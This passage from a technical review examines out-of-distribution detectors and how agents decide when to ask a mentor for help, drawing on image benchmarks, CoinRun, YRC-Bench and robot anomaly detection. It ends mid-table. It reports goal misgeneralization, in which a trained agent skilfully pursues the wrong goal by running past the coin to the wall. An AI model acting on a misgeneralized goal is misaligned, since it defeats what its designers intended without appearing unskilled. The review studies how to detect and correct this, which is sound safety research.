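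With $k = 1$, this is the plain ask-or-act rule applied to normalised features. Sun and colleagues use $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 1000$ for ImageNet, which makes the score less sensitive to a few odd training images. These values would be awkward for an agent that learns from its queries. With $k = 50$, after one demonstration at a new kind of state, 49 of the agent's 50 nearest neighbours would still be far away, so it would keep asking until it had about 50 similar examples.

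Searching a large memory is slow, and there are two common ways to speed it up. Sun and colleagues keep a random 1% of the training images and reduce $k$ from 1,000 to 10. This cuts the time per image from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds, the same as MSP, and raises FPR95 only from 38.5% to 39.2%. The other way is *approximate search*, where a program groups the stored vectors and looks only in the groups that seem closest, so it may miss the true nearest neighbour.

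On images, almost nothing is lost because each class has hundreds of similar examples. An agent's memory may hold a single example of how to reach around a vase, and keeping 1% of the memory would delete it 99 times out of 100. If $k$ is 1 and the program computes exact distances to the examples it checks, both shortcuts can only overestimate the nearest-neighbour distance. The agent then asks for help too often, which is the safer error. It loses this protection if the designer then loosens the threshold to restore 95% acceptance.

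### Early results, 2018 to 2022

Lee and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, on unfamiliar images of house numbers. MSP had an AUROC of 89.9% and an FPR95 of 67.5%. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 93.9% and an FPR95 of 45.5%, which two additions improved to 99.1% and 3.6%. One combined scores from several layers of the network, and the other changed each image slightly to make it look more familiar before scoring it.

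Lee and colleagues tuned these additions on 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar dataset they were testing on. When they tuned on artificially altered copies of familiar images instead, FPR95 on house numbers rose from 8.1% to 58.1% for one network trained on CIFAR-100. An agent's designer also has to tune without examples of the unfamiliar inputs the agent will meet, or under worse conditions.

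Sun and colleagues compared the two kinds of distance on the same networks, averaging the results over five unfamiliar datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. *Contrastive* training pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes images of different classes apart.

| Score | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | ImageNet, AUROC | ImageNet, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.9% | 57.7% | 82.0% | 67.0% |
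| Mahalanobis | 86.5% | 37.9% | 55.5% | 87.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 94.6% | 29.2% | 84.4% | 54.7% |
| Mahalanobis, contrastive training | 97.2% | 16.5% | 80.1% | 63.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, contrastive training | 97.9% | 11.1% | 90.9% | 38.5% |

The averages combine very different results. Without contrastive training, the nearest-neighbour detector on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 11% for close-ups of textures but 78% for photographs of places.

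Nearest neighbours beat Mahalanobis in every comparison in this table, but not in every later test. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 ImageNet networks. On a ResNet-50, the design that Sun and colleagues also used for ImageNet, Mahalanobis had an FPR95 of 49.5% and nearest neighbours 67.8%. On a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, Mahalanobis had 95.5% and nearest neighbours 47.0%. The unfamiliar datasets were only partly the same, but the better distance can evidently differ between two networks of the same design. A designer therefore has to test the detector on the agent's own network.

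### Near and far images in current tests

The standard benchmark is OpenOOD, which fixes the datasets and separates *near* from *far* unfamiliar images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covers nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and finds that none always wins. For CIFAR-10, near images show other specific objects, such as bottles and apples, while far images show digits, textures or scenery. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, and the benchmark's designers could not separate near from far by meaning. They instead grouped the datasets by how difficult they were for detectors and labelled the harder ones near.

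Müller and Hein's improvement to the Mahalanobis score is to normalise the features, as Sun and colleagues do, before computing the class centres and the covariance. Averaged over the 44 networks and five unfamiliar datasets, this lowered FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, against 48.9% for nearest neighbours and 52.7% for MSP. They give results for each dataset on three of the networks, and averaging those separately for near and far images gives:

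| Score | FPR95, near images | FPR95, far images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58% | 37% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61% | 21% |
| Mahalanobis | 58% | 20% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 54% | 20% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 44% | 15% |

Every distance beats MSP comfortably on far images, but nearest neighbours do slightly worse than MSP on near images, where even the best score accepts 44% of the unfamiliar images. Distance scores also do poorly on near images with smaller networks. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 68.8% for the plain Mahalanobis score with a ResNet-18 on OpenOOD's near images. Adjusting the covariance for each image raises this to 79.8%.

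Even these results may overstate how well the detectors work. All three networks in the table had first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that also supplied the images for one of the two near datasets. That dataset's classes were unfamiliar only in that they were missing from the final list of 1,000 labels. However, Müller and Hein note that most of the OpenOOD datasets contain some familiar images by mistake, which makes detectors look worse than they are.

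Strange images are not always easy to detect either. In a set of tests with 17 kinds of artificial image, such as noise or a single colour, a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images of that kind. The plain Mahalanobis score failed between 5 and 14 of the tests, depending on the network. Plain black images, which a robot's camera might produce if its lens were covered, tend to have short feature vectors and so are wrongly scored as familiar. Mahalanobis++, which normalises the feature vectors, passed all 17 tests on each of the three networks that Müller and Hein highlight.

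Results improved gradually in 2026. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the spread of an image's distances to the classes as well as the smallest distance, because a familiar image tends to lie much closer to one class than to the others. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, divide the smallest distance by the variance of all the class distances, so no constant needs tuning. Their method beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks, with an average AUROC of 89.1% on ImageNet and 80.8% on CIFAR-100.

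Other recent tests are less encouraging. On *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images, one nearest-neighbour detector had an FPR95 of 62% on near images and 34% on the group labelled "extreme". A method that compares correlations among features had 35% and 0% on the same network. On one network in *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), the energy score had an AUROC of 65% on near images but only 53% on far ones, which are supposedly easy. Adding a second signal from the features raised these figures to 78% and 77%.

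OpenOOD also has a *full-spectrum* test, in which the detector should accept altered versions of familiar things, such as a blurred photo of a dog, and reject only new classes. All current methods performed much worse on this test.

### Feature collapse

*Feature collapse* occurs when a network maps different inputs to nearly the same features. Training can encourage this because a classifier only needs features that help it choose between its labels. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Telling cats from airplanes does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the dogs' features fell among those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

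Collapse is worse for an agent than an ordinary detection error because it can make the agent least likely to ask for help when its proposed action is wrong. If the policy and the detector use the same features, and a kitchen with a vase has nearly the same features as one without a vase, the policy proposes its usual sweep of the arm and the detector measures a short distance, so the agent is unlikely to ask.

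Detectors can partly fail because of something as incidental as colour. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested detectors on photographs of pills and metal nuts with foreign marks on them. Detectors did better when the mark was similar in colour to the region the network relied on. For pills, the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 78% for similarly coloured marks and 71% for others. For metal nuts, another feature-based method had 79% for similarly coloured marks and 42% for others, which is worse than guessing. A robot that has learned to look for white cups might therefore recognise a white vase as unfamiliar more readily than a blue one.

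Training the classifier better does not necessarily improve detection. As Ren and colleagues trained a network to classify DNA sequences, its test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, but the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis score fell from 66% to 53%. Collapse cannot fully explain this, because detection by relative distance improved on the same features over the same training. The features still contained some of the information needed for detection, but the plain distance gave it too little weight.

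One remedy is to stop the network from shrinking distances too much. Many networks consist of *residual* layers, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$, so that $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If the correction never changes by more than $c$ times as much as the input, with $c$ below 1, then

$$(1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

*Spectral normalisation* enforces such a limit by scaling down a layer's weights when they are too large. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), which Jeremiah Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines this with a final layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

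The limit rules out complete collapse, but it can be weak. With $c = 0.5$ and ten layers, the network may still shrink a difference to $0.5^{10}$, about a thousandth of its original size. The limit also preserves distance between the inputs, and a small vase adds little to that distance. Müller and Hein write that a related approach, which trains with spectral normalisation and then fits a Gaussian distribution to each class, has worked in small tests. Attempts to adapt it to existing ImageNet networks have so far failed.

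Richer training has had a larger measured effect. In Sun and colleagues' tests, contrastive training lowered the nearest-neighbour FPR95 from 29.2% to 11.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.7% to 38.5% on ImageNet. Ren and colleagues took a network pretrained on a large image collection and trained it further on CIFAR-100. Its plain Mahalanobis AUROC for CIFAR-10 images was 94.4%, compared with 74.9% for a network trained from scratch. But the large collection probably included many cats and trucks, so the network probably already had features for the "unfamiliar" classes. A designer can't count on earlier training to cover everything unfamiliar that an agent will meet.

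### The criticism by Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues consider collapse one symptom of a deeper error, which is that these detectors don't test whether an input came from a different distribution. A feature-based detector measures whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, while MSP and similar methods measure whether the model is unsure which label to choose. Li and colleagues argue that no small change to the score can fix this, since a classifier learns only what separates its own classes.

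They divide the errors of the Mahalanobis score into two main parts. The first is irreducible error, which they measure by training a simple linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images and counting its mistakes. This error was over 5% on a difficult near dataset, even with one of the largest networks they tested, a vision model trained on images from across the internet.

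The second part comes from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated a given unfamiliar dataset from ImageNet, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others, so the designer would have to know what the agent will meet before choosing directions.

The second point seems more important, and Lee and Kang's measurements support it. They fitted a linear detector to the features of ImageNet networks, using half of an unfamiliar dataset, and tested it on the other half. The average AUROC was 98.9%, so the features contained nearly all the information needed to detect these datasets. But the detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. When they fitted the same kind of detector on the other unfamiliar datasets and tested it on one it had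 never seen, AUROC fell to 91.7%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% of their score that uses no unfamiliar images.

A detector trained on past cases where an agent needed help may not recognize new kinds of cases. For example, a thousand examples of spilled coffee may teach it to recognize only spilled coffee. The one safe exception Lee and Kang found was choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset.

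Other parts of the criticism are less convincing. Li and colleagues argue that model uncertainty, including disagreement within an ensemble, must fail as a measure of unfamiliarity because it disappears as familiar data accumulate. Their experiment supports this for a model whose only uncertain part is the final linear layer. But whole networks can give the same outputs on every familiar image and different outputs elsewhere, because the familiar data do not determine their outputs there. Li and colleagues also describe MSP as highly competitive, which is hard to reconcile with its average FPR95 of 52.7% in Müller and Hein's tests, against 34.9% for Mahalanobis++. Changing the score can remove a good share of the errors, though it does not solve the problem.

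Collapse is sometimes harmless, since the proofs never require an agent to know which distribution a state came from. If a delivery robot has learned to stop for cats and its features do not distinguish cats from dogs, it will correctly stop for dogs too. Collapse is dangerous when it hides a difference that never affected the action in training but does now, as with the vase.

Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should handle a change or report it, because methods that help with one can hurt the other. In their test, outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. A coffee robot with the same training might ask about more vases but work less well at a green countertop.

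### What the scores mean for an agent

Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 steps are unfamiliar, and its detector has an FPR95 of 30%, about midway between Mahalanobis++'s results on near and far images. The agent then asks for help in 70 of the unfamiliar states, misses the other 30, and makes 495 needless queries, so only 12% of its 565 queries are useful. If just ten steps were unfamiliar, about 1.4% of its queries would be useful, and a mentor might well stop reading them carefully.

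If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar states follow bell curves of equal width, an FPR95 of 30% corresponds to an AUROC of about 94%, and other thresholds would give:

| False alarms among familiar states | Needless queries | Unfamiliar states missed | Share of queries that are useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,980 | 9 | 4% |
| 5% | 495 | 30 | 12% |
| 1% | 99 | 56 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 82 | 64% |

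A fixed false-alarm rate also makes the number of queries grow in proportion to time. At 5%, the agent makes about 50,000 needless queries in every million steps, whereas the proofs guarantee a query rate that falls towards zero. The false-alarm rate can fall if the agent adds every answer to its memory and keeps the distance threshold fixed, because each false alarm then makes nearby states familiar. But it stays at 5% if the designer keeps resetting the threshold to reject 5% of familiar states, as in the image benchmarks.

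Misses also accumulate. If each miss has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent has a 74% chance of surviving 30 misses, but only a 5% chance of surviving 300.

The regret bound from the proofs shows the same problem. Suppose the detector is otherwise exact but misses an unfamiliar state at random with probability $m$. A wrong proposal in a familiar state still costs at most $L\varepsilon$, but in an unfamiliar state it now costs up to 1 whenever the detector misses. With at most $R$ expected mistakes,

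$$\text{total regret} \;\le\; R\,(L\varepsilon + m)$$

In the earlier example with one number per state and a million steps, $R$ was about 32 and the bound about $0.03L$. With a miss rate of $m = 0.3$, the bound rises by almost 10, which would allow nearly ten fatal errors. Keeping the increase to 0.03 would require a miss rate of about 0.1%, and longer runs would require an even lower rate because $R$ keeps growing.

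This calculation assumes that the detector's misses are independent of the agent's mistakes. Feature collapse makes the two occur together, so $m$ should be the miss rate among states where the proposed action is wrong, which could be much higher than the average miss rate on a benchmark.

A detector's misses may also persist from one step to the next, because successive camera frames are nearly identical, and so are their features. A detector that misses the vase in the first frame may well miss it in every frame until the arm hits it. If misses were independent at each step, a detector that misses 30% of unfamiliar states would miss the vase five times in a row only 0.24% of the time, and a robot that approaches slowly would almost certainly ask before reaching it.

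## Simulated agents that ask for help when a state looks unfamiliar

Tests on images measure how well a detector separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but not whether an agent using it asks for help before making a mistake. Researchers have studied this in video games and robot simulators, where mistakes harm nobody and a second trained agent can serve as the mentor.

### The coin and the wall

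CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts at the left end and has to reach a coin, jumping over gaps and avoiding monsters and lava. The coin is the only source of reward, usually 10 points. A level also ends if the agent hits an obstacle or after 1,000 steps, according to *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023).

In the standard training levels, the coin is always at the right end. Plaut reports that by the end of training an agent collects it in about 95% of levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still jumped the gaps and dodged the monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the right wall. During training, reaching the wall had also meant getting the coin.

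They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that in unfamiliar states the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that fell into every gap in the new levels would instead have lost its skill, which is easier to notice. As with the coffee robot's vase, the training data fit both goals equally well, so the agent can't work out the right one by itself.

More varied training solves this problem. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues found that the more often they placed the coin randomly in training, the less often the agent ignored it. Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But a developer has to know, or find out in time, that the coin's position matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes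 a method that doesn't require the developer to know the wrong goal in advance, but it assumes that once someone has identified levels that separate the two goals, the agent can train in them with a reliable reward. Where no such levels are available before deployment, the paper points to asking for help as an alternative.

Another possibility is to predict which wrong goal an agent will pursue from the way it was trained. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this with agents from over 100 training pipelines, testing each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. With reliable predictions, a designer would know which changes an agent needs to ask about, but the agent would still have to recognise them.

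### The first test of asking for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained two agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The first agent learned on levels with a coin at the right end, and the second, which served as the mentor, learned on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 test levels where the coin had been moved, and could ask the mentor for help.

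When the agent asked for help, the mentor chose its action for one step. The agent then took back control and decided again whether to ask. It did not learn from the mentor's answers.

The first five methods used the policy's outputs. The agent asked for help when its MSP or maximum logit was low, when the probability or logit of the action it had drawn was low, or when the *entropy* was high, meaning the probabilities were spread evenly over many actions. Two other methods used deep SVDD, which scores a state by its distance from the centre of the familiar data. One used the raw image, and the other used features from the policy network's second-to-last layer. A random baseline asked with a fixed probability at every step.

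Trinh and colleagues compared the methods' average returns at the same query rate. They did not set a penalty for queries, because the appropriate penalty varies so much between applications.

Every method did better than the agent without help, even when queries were very rare. The five output-based methods performed about equally well. Deep SVDD on the features did clearly better than these five, and deep SVDD on raw images did only barely better. But random queries significantly outperformed all five output-based methods and did about as well as deep SVDD.

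A competent mentor can raise an agent's return even if the agent asks for help at random, regardless of the state. A test of whether a detector is useful therefore has to show that the detector beats random queries made at the same rate, not just that it improves on the unaided agent.

The output-based methods did badly because the agent usually asked for help too late. It mostly asked after reaching the right wall, when it had already made the mistake the query was supposed to prevent, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Random queries came throughout the level, so the mentor had more chances to steer the agent towards the coin in time.

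Trinh and colleagues suggest that at the wall the agent may register that there is no coin and that the level hasn't ended as expected. A simpler explanation may be that the agent would rarely have spent time at the wall during training, because levels ended when it touched the coin. It could therefore be uncertain there without representing the coin.

The query rates also suggest that the agent's outputs barely changed in response to the new levels. The thresholds were percentiles of the training scores, and one set to trigger queries on 20% of training steps triggered them on almost exactly 20% of test steps. If the moved coin had been in view for 10% of steps, a detector that recognised it every time and had a 5% false-alarm rate elsewhere would have asked for help on 14.5% of steps instead of 5%.

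*When to ASK* (2026) describes a trained PPO agent that consults a language model when uncertain. The method assumes that agents are highly uncertain in out-of-distribution states. In CoinRun, this seems true at the wall but not at the coin, where the agent most needs help.

### What the features leave out

To find out how much better an agent could do if it knew when to ask, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies that only decided whether the agent or the mentor should act. These policies are not a practical solution, because they trained directly on levels with moved coins, with the mentor available.

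Both did much better than every detector and than random queries. They even beat the mentor playing alone, presumably because the mentor and the agent asking for help were each better in some situations. A good division of labour can therefore exceed the mentor's performance, which is the standard used in the proofs.

The two policies received different inputs and learned to ask in different places.

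| Input to the query policy | Asks when the coin is present | Asks when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

The policy that used the raw image asked for help only when the coin was there, and then only about one time in nine. A good rule therefore doesn't need to ask about every unfamiliar state, because help at one or two decisive moments can be enough. The policy that used the agent's features seemed to ignore the coin and asked near ledges instead. This worked because many coins in its training levels lay on ledges, where the mentor could guide the agent to the right landing place.

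Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. During training, moving right was the correct choice whether or not the coin was visible, so training on the reward did little to make the network encode it.

If they are right, this is an extreme case of feature collapse, and no distance between these features can reveal that the coin has moved. For example, a network might have three features: the distance to the next ledge, the ledge's height and the distance to the nearest monster. In training, the agent stored (2, 1, 6) and jumped. In the test, it meets the same ledge and monster, but with a coin at the foot of the ledge. The features are again (2, 1, 6), so the nearest-neighbour distance is exactly 0 and the agent jumps over the coin. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, and neither would a larger memory, since adding examples can't increase the distance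 to the nearest one.

Other scores computed from the same features have the same problem. MSP, the maximum logit and deep SVDD would give the same values if the coin were absent. The members of an ensemble that shared these features would also disagree no more than they did on the familiar state. If the encoding included the coin's position, a state with the coin in the middle of the level would be far from every training example, so an agent with an exact distance oracle for that encoding could ask for help as soon as the coin came into view.

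However, the evidence about the features is indirect. The policy that used them may have relied on ledges because that rule was easy to learn, even if the features contained some weak information about the coin. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is on the screen. Trinh and colleagues also infer that a good strategy for asking must suit the agent's training algorithm, but results from one algorithm in one game can't establish that.

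Using the raw image avoids the agent's blind spot, but the coin is very small. If it is four pixels wide and four high in a 64 by 64 pixel image, it covers 0.4% of the image. Differences in the background, the ground and the monsters easily outweigh it. Trinh and colleagues suggest this may be why deep SVDD did only slightly better on images than the output-based methods. The policy trained on moved coins could use the image well because it learned from its rewards which pixels mattered.

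### Letting the mentor finish the level

Asking for help one step at a time is strange when a movement such as a jump takes several steps. If an agent asks at random on 10% of steps, the mentor controls all of a given five-step jump only once in 100,000 times. The agent controls the whole jump in 59% of cases, and nearly all the others mix actions from two policies that may lead to different places.

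In a follow-up, *Getting by Goal Misgeneralization with a Little Help from an Expert*, Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026) let the mentor keep control for the rest of the level after the first query. Plaut, a co-author, summarised the paper in the research agenda while it was still under submission. Plaut argues that this rule suits high-stakes uses, where the mentor should take over whenever there is substantial uncertainty.

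The baseline decides at random at the start of each level whether to call the mentor. Its average return lies on a straight line between the agent's and the mentor's. If the agent alone averages 8.2 and the mentor 9.6, asking in half of the levels gives 8.9. A detector is useful only if its results lie above this line.

The two best methods were simple. One asked for help when the maximum softmax probability (MSP) fell below a threshold, and the other asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step. More elaborate detectors, including an ensemble and deep SVDD, did not beat the random baseline. Plaut describes even the best methods as moderately successful at most.

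There was also little room for improvement, since the average returns on Plaut's plot run only from about 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10. The agent that heads for the wall therefore still gets the coin in roughly four levels out of five, presumably because it often runs into the coin on the way. Perfect timing could change the outcome in only about one level in seven, so CoinRun is a rather insensitive test of whether a detector works.

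Asking with a fixed probability works because the agent spends more steps in levels it fails than in levels it completes. If it asks with probability 0.2% at every step, it has only an 11% chance of asking in a level that it finishes in 60 steps. If it misses the coin and stands at the wall until the time limit of 1,000 steps, the chance rises to 86%. The rule therefore concentrates queries in levels where something has gone wrong, without examining the state. Plaut compares this to asking for help after working on a task for a while without solving it.

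The new handover rule may also explain why MSP did better here than in the first test. If the agent asks only at the wall, a mentor who takes over permanently can often walk back to the coin, but a mentor who controls a single step moves the agent one step left, and the agent then turns round again.

Both methods might fail if reaching the wrong goal did harm, which Plaut gives as the main caveat about the fixed probability. In CoinRun, reaching the wall only wastes time. If the agent reached the wall after 60 steps and died on touching it, a 0.2% chance of asking per step would save it in only 11% of levels. To have a 90% chance of asking before the wall, the agent would need to ask with a probability of about 3.8% per step, and it would then also call the mentor in most of the levels it could have finished by itself. Plaut proposes a version of CoinRun in which the agent dies if it reaches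 the wrong goal. This would show much more clearly whether a detector can recognise the change early enough.

Plaut argues that the elaborate detectors did poorly because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those researchers usually test them on. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the evidence about missing features. It also means that good results on images of house numbers or textures are weak evidence that a detector will work for an agent whose goal has become ambiguous.

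### Nineteen environments and no overall winner

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these results extend beyond one game. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), covers 19 environments: three grid mazes from MiniGrid, 11 video games from Procgen and five simulated robot tasks from CLIPort with instructions given in words. The agent masters the training tasks alone, then faces different tasks with a mentor it has never worked with. At each step, the agent can hand control to the mentor or take it back.

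The mentors are simulated. For the mazes and games, they are PPO agents trained on the test tasks, and for the robot tasks they are programs with handwritten rules. Simulated mentors make it easy to run many experiments, but Danesh and colleagues note that they may lack the variability and biases of human mentors.

Unlike Trinh and colleagues, Danesh and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's score for each step under the mentor's control. The penalty is $\alpha \bar R$, where $\bar R$ is the mentor's average reward per step and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If the mentor earns 10 points in a typical level of 50 steps, $\bar R$ is 0.2. At $\alpha = 0.5$, an agent that earns 10 points with 20 steps of help has a net score of $10 - 20 \times 0.1 = 8$. At $\alpha = 1$, its net score is 6, the same as an agent that never asks for help and succeeds in 60% of levels. They test six values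 of $\alpha$ and use the area under the resulting curve as a method's overall score.

Choosing a threshold is difficult because the designer has neither the test tasks nor the mentor in advance. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate requests for help on the training tasks. They train a weaker version of the agent, for example with half the usual PPO training or with 10 demonstrations instead of 100, and use the fully trained agent as its mentor. The designer tries several thresholds in this simulation and keeps the one that gives the best score.

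The rehearsal requires an estimate of how well the agent will do on the test tasks, so that the copy can be weakened to about the same level. Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not make the copy weak enough, so the selection of 19 environments favours this approach.

They compared 23 methods, using more than 2,600 query policies. Three were fixed rules: always ask, never ask, and toss a fair coin at every step. Another asked at random with a probability chosen in the rehearsal. Five used the policy's outputs, including MSP, energy and the gap between the two highest probabilities. Seven used Deep SVDD, one for each combination of the raw observation, the agent's features and its action probabilities. The last seven learned a query policy directly on the test tasks from the same combinations of inputs, as an upper limit on what is achievable.

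| Finding | Number of environments |
|---|---|
| Most first places for any one practical method | 3 of 19 |
| First place for some method chosen in the rehearsal | 14 of 19 |
| Output-based methods significantly better than deep SVDD | 10 of 19 |
| Substantial improvement from learning on the test tasks | 10 of 19 |
| Raw observations better than the agent's internal signals alone, when learning on the test tasks | 15 of 19 |

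No single detector was best across environments. Methods chosen in the rehearsal came first in 14 environments, and a fixed rule came first in the other five. Random asking with a tuned probability again did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. First places are a crude measure when many methods have similar scores, but a detector that reliably identified when the agent needed help should have come first more than three times.

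The result for deep SVDD deserves some caution because Danesh and colleagues used a software library's default settings, and it was the only detector in the comparison designed specifically for unfamiliar inputs. They recommend the less computationally demanding output-based methods when a shift mainly affects the agent's behaviour rather than the appearance of its surroundings. That seems a reasonable starting point, but it isn't evidence against distance-based detection in general.

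None of these three studies includes the nearest-neighbour distance that the plain ask-or-act rule relies on. Deep SVDD measures distance to a single centre, which can be large for a familiar state and small for an unfamiliar one. A direct test would use the distance to the closest stored state, and for CoinRun it would also need an encoding in which the coin's position affects that distance.

Danesh and colleagues also investigated what limits the practical methods. Choosing thresholds under the true test conditions hardly helped, except in two games, CoinRun and Bossfight. Learning a query policy on the test tasks helped much more. They conclude that a single threshold on a single score is too simple a rule and that researchers should explore richer ones. This may be right, but the learned policy was also trained on the test tasks with the real mentor, so some of its advantage may come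 from that training rather than from its greater complexity. An agent facing truly unfamiliar states wouldn't have had such training.

The rehearsal has a similar limitation for goal misgeneralization. A half-trained agent mostly fails because it lacks skill, and it is probably uncertain when it fails. The CoinRun agent that runs to the wall is skilled and confident, so a threshold that worked in the rehearsal might not make it ask for help. YRC-Bench doesn't settle this for CoinRun, because its version changes the difficulty of the levels.

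### Changes in physics and sensors

Other researchers test detection without a mentor. They change a simulated environment before or during a run and measure whether a detector flags the change. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) describe existing work on such detection in reinforcement learning as limited.

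An early test, *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), changed the physics of simple simulated tasks and corrupted the images in visual ones. Ensembles detected these changes best. Later tests changed gravity and the mass of a simulated body. *DEEDEE* (2025) mentions them in its description of PEDM, a detector that predicts how the state should change from one step to the next.

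*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) adds disturbances whose values are related over time. For example, a sensor might measure a robot's speed with errors of 0.4, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.4 on successive steps, which largely cancel out. Errors of 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 are the same size but all positive, so they could slowly steer the robot off course. A detector that examines one step at a time may classify both sequences as normal.

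Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, treats the observations as a time series and extracts features describing how they change over time. It passes these features to several *isolation forests*, which detect values that random cuts easily separate from the rest. Among the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50, a random cut between 1 and 50 isolates the 50 94% of the time, while isolating the 2 always takes at least two cuts. The researchers report that DEXTER reliably detected anomalies across their scenarios and did better than earlier OOD detectors and statistical methods for finding sudden changes.

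Mittag and colleagues cover sensor faults, disturbances to the dynamics and slow shifts in the environment. Their results on the lunar lander, the other detection studies and the tests of asking for help give this picture:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Corrupted observations | Several detectors accurate on the lunar lander; ensembles best in the 2021 benchmark |
| Changed physical parameters | Ensembles best in the 2021 benchmark |
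| Disturbances related over time | DEXTER reliable in its designers' tests |
| Delayed observations, or actions with changed effects | Difficult on the lunar lander |
| A coin in a new place | Elaborate detectors no better than random queries |

The successes with physics and sensors don't carry over to the coin, because those changes give a detector evidence that moving the coin doesn't. Lower gravity alters every jump, so a detector that predicts the next state can pick up the change each time the agent leaves the ground. Moving the coin doesn't affect how the agent runs, jumps or falls, so the next state matches the prediction until the agent touches the coin, and by then it no longer needs help.

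An agent may ask for help for too long even when its detector is correct. Once gravity has changed, nearly every state is unfamiliar, and a mentor would have to stay in control until gravity returned to normal. The agents in the proofs avoid this by storing the mentor's answers. In the CoinRun and YRC-Bench tests, the agent's policy doesn't change and its detector doesn't store the answers, so these experiments can't show whether the agent would ask for help less often with experience. Plaut lists learning from the mentor's demonstrations in CoinRun as future work.

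## Robots and vehicles that call for help

The agents in CoinRun received their mentor's answer instantly, but a drone keeps moving while it waits for help. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for this situation. A fast check measures how far the robot's current observation is from its past experience. If the distance is large, a slower language model assesses the danger in place of a mentor.

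### A fast distance check and a slow helper

The system works as follows.

1. Before deployment, the robot records what it observes on ordinary runs where it performs well. An object detector lists the objects in each camera image. A language model converts this list, with a description of the robot's task, into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that serves as the features.
2. In use, the robot computes the embedding of its present observation and finds the most similar stored ones. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which ranks them in the same order as the distance between normalised features.
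3. The designer scores each stored observation against all the others and sets the threshold at the value that 95% of these scores stay below.
4. If the present observation exceeds the threshold, a larger language model receives the description of the scene and chooses whether the robot should carry on or head for one of several prepared refuges, such as another landing site.
5. Until the answer arrives, the robot follows a path from which it can still reach every refuge on offer.

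Sinha and colleagues first tested the detector on written descriptions of scenes. In the hardest set, 18,400 scenes for an air taxi, it classified 94% correctly with an embedding model of 7 billion parameters and 93% with a model about 1/64 that size. GPT-4 classified 75% correctly when asked directly whether a scene was unusual, and 86% when it reasoned step by step. However, the detector's memory covered nearly all the ordinary objects in the test. With poorer coverage, it can mistake a swarming flock of birds for the single bird that the aircraft often flies past.

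With full coverage, the choice of distance formula made little difference for most embedding models. The encoding seems to matter much more, judging by a simulated driving test in which the car had to detect a stop sign printed on a billboard or a truck carrying unlit traffic lights.

| Encoding | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the car's own object detector, with Mahalanobis distance | 40% | 13% |
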